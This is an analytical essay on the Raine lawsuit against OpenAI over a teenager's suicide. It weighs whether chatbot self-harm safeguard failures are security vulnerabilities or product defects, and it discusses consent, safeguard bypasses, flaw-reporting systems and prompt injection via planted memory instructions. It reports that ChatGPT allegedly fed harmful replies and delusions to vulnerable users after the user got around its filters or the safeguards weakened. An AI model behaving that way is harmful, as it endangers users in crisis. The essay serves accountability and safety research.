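OpenAI denied in court on 25 November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that to the extent that anything "caused" the death, the harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Its terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of facts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over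 liability for teen’s suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also says he intentionally worked around its safety filters.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The referrals also don't support the misuse argument much. If ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, it had often detected signs of danger, so a workaround can't explain every reply he received.

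Outsiders can't easily check either account. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed.

### Where the case stands

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine with eleven other cases on 3 February 2026 and paused them all until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits. According to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years. In late July the judge was still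 planning how to proceed, so a verdict in Raine is probably a long way off.

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis, including to parents, that its products are safe. Some of the eight also say in their complaints that users can easily get around certain guardrails. OpenAI treats Adam's alleged workaround as his misuse, but on the states' theory an easy workaround is evidence against the company, because it had presented the product as safe.

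### Vulnerability, defect or neither?

The failure that the Raines allege is not a vulnerability under the first half of the CVE definition, because nobody read private data, altered records or took the service down. For the same reason, CVSS 3.1 would score it zero, and its calculation would not include the user's death.

The policy definitions fit this case slightly better. OpenAI had an explicit rule against enabling self-harm, and the ISO definition, which doesn't mention an attacker, covers behaviour that violates a security policy. But the rule was meant to protect people's health, not to control access, so it is hard to call it a security policy. NIST's most common wording covers a weakness that a threat source could "trigger" as well as exploit. A long conversation might trigger a failure that nobody intended, though it would be strange to call a distressed teenager a threat source.

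By Chen's questions, Adam is clearly the victim, but there is no attacker, except on OpenAI's account, which makes Adam the attacker too. That puts the case in the same group as the pirate poem and the script that runs in its author's own browser. Asking who wrote the harmful text, the question that separated EchoLeak from self-XSS, gives the same result, because no outsider planted anything in Adam's conversations. These tests show whether one person has gained power to another's detriment, but they don't measure how badly a product has failed the person using it.

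OpenAI's account makes the case look more like a security problem than the family's does. If Adam got around the filters, he defeated a control, as Donald did at Eurostar. If the safeguards weakened as he talked, or OpenAI's rules favored continuing the conversation, the product failed in ordinary use.

Product liability law has a category for that kind of failure. As the Raines describe California's rules, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the danger in the design outweighs its benefits. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about or could have known about.

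| | Security vulnerability | Design defect, as the Raines state the law |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually someone who could exploit the flaw | Not required |
| Standard | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, or a security policy | What consumers expect, or whether the risks outweigh the benefits |
| Harm to the user alone | Vendors usually count it only if someone else attacked the user | Counts |
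| Actual injury | Not required | Required for a claim like theirs |

OpenAI's misuse argument largely depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable. The company had written rules for conversations with suicidal users, so it evidently expected such conversations. It could still argue that it didn't foresee how a particular user would get around its filters. If the family proves that the design was defective, they still have to show that the defect contributed to Adam's death. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the cases apply traditional theories to a new technology, so it is also uncertain how well these rules fit a chatbot.

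Another pair of lawsuits shows how liability law treats a user and a third party harmed by the same chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His mother's estate is suing in state court and his in federal court, both for strict liability and negligence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won’t be halted* (2026).

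OpenAI argued that the federal case should not go ahead alongside the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as writing that the question of what caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with what caused the user's. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, but his ruling treats the user's death as a separate matter for a court to consider. Many bug bounty rules would consider only the harm to the mother.

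### A content issue with no severity rating

Microsoft gives no severity ratings to content issues, so a reply that encourages a user to die appears in the same unranked list as profanity. Microsoft says it welcomes such reports, and the missing rating doesn't mean it considers them minor. But severity ratings help a company decide what to fix first. Microsoft says the arrangement applies "at this stage", so it may add ratings later.

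OpenAI's decision to handle model behaviour outside its CVE policy does little harm in itself to ChatGPT's users, because they couldn't update a model on the company's servers anyway. But they lack the kind of information a public record would contain.

The family took the 73.5% score from the technical report that OpenAI published with its next major model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, nearly four months after Adam died. An earlier public notice that GPT-4o's self-harm safeguards did worse in long conversations could have helped parents and schools decide how far to trust the model. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI first learned of the problem, but no existing vulnerability catalogue would have prompted the company to tell them sooner.

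### Does getting past a safeguard amount to consent?

Companies that exclude harm that affects only the attacker often seem to assume that people who attack themselves have accepted the result. That is convincing for the pirate poem, because the user knows what they are asking for, wants it and can easily live with it. In Adam's case, OpenAI argues that he misused the product, not that he agreed to be harmed. But breaking a rule isn't the same as accepting what follows. A driver who speeds, for example, hasn't consented to having brakes that fail.

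Adam's age makes it harder to argue that he consented, because parents and the law don't normally let a 16-year-old decide a matter this serious. OpenAI's products now reflect that. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them receive safety notifications, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The Raines say the controls are inadequate because parents have to find them and switch them on.

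Parental controls can also turn a safety failure into a security one. If a teenager could change a setting reserved for the parent's account, that would be an ordinary permission flaw, even if it endangered only the teenager. The teenager's consent wouldn't matter, because OpenAI had given the parent control of that setting.

Distress weakens consent at any age. A person in crisis may want something they would have rejected a week earlier and would reject again a week later. In a February 2026 update, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user might need support. A user who signs up while well consents in advance to protection they may not want when they need it. It would be hard to argue that their behaviour in a later crisis cancels that decision.

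The consent argument is weakest for safeguards meant to protect people from themselves. Some casinos let gamblers put themselves on a list of people to turn away. If a gambler on the list persuades staff to let them in, the casino can hardly claim this proves the list was unnecessary, since the list exists for the times when the gambler wants to get in. A self-harm safeguard likewise exists mainly for users who want an answer that could hurt them. If getting past it always counted as consent, no bypass could ever count as a failure of the safeguard.

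This doesn't make the operator responsible for everything a determined user does. No filter catches every request, and strict ones also obstruct novelists, nurses and bereaved people who have good reasons to discuss suicide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that restrictions adopted for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful to many users with no mental health problems. A healthy adult who knowingly defeats a filter and gets bad investment advice has a much weaker complaint than a teenager in a crisis. Responsibility should also depend on how hard the safeguard was to defeat and whether the operator noticed the danger and did nothing.

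The consent argument also doesn't cover safeguards that fail by themselves. A user who keeps talking until the model's training no longer constrains its replies hasn't bypassed anything.

### One reporting system or several?

A lawsuit like the Raines' begins after somebody has been hurt. People who notice a problem with a safeguard need somewhere to report it so that it can be fixed earlier. Longpre and co-authors argued in 2025 for a reporting system for all AI flaws, not just security flaws. Piao and colleagues describe calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. The proposed scope includes bias and misuse.

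Their findings support a broad scope. They compared vendors' policies with 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 320 of which involved the vendors they studied most closely. Vendors and academic researchers mostly focused on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents concerned unsafe content. The database probably exaggerates the difference, because it relies on submissions from journalists, researchers and the public, who can see a harmful reply more easily than a theft of data. Even so, a reporting system that accepts only security flaws would miss many of the failures people notice.

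Legal protection matters particularly to researchers who test self-harm safeguards, because OpenAI's ban on asking ChatGPT for self-harm advice, taken literally, also applies to a researcher checking whether it refuses. Piao and colleagues found promises of legal protection in 67% of the reporting policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of those that don't. Researchers who test a product from a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may therefore be taking a legal risk by reporting what they find.

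The relays would help because many companies build chatbots on the same few models. If a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, the problem may affect a tutoring app and a shop's chatbot as well as the developer's own. A report sent only to the shop probably wouldn't reach the others. A common system would also spare people from having to classify the flaws they report. If a chatbot suddenly encourages a user to self-harm, the user can't easily tell whether the model failed by itself or a web page planted an instruction in its memory. The second case would be a security flaw as well as a safety failure.

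There are good reasons to keep some of the work separate, though. Judging a reply to a suicidal user takes clinical knowledge, which a security team may not have. The evidence is often someone's most private conversations. The two kinds of flaw also call for different rules on secrecy. OpenAI asks security researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, which denies attackers a head start. When a flaw can harm users without an attacker, secrecy mainly keeps users and parents from protecting themselves. Publishing the exact wording that defeats a safeguard could still put people at risk, however.

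OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, which is reasonable for most software bugs but far too slow if a report shows that a particular user is in danger now. Large numbers of complaints about offensive or mistaken replies could also delay urgent security repairs.

Most of these objections concern what happens after a report arrives. A company could accept reports of every kind of flaw through one form, promise the same legal protection to everyone who uses it, and send each report to security engineers, clinicians or both. That seems better than expecting a parent or researcher to tell a content issue from a vulnerability. The form could ask for the model's version, the length of the conversation, how often the failure recurs and who could be hurt, but the question about how an attacker would exploit the flaw would have to be optional.
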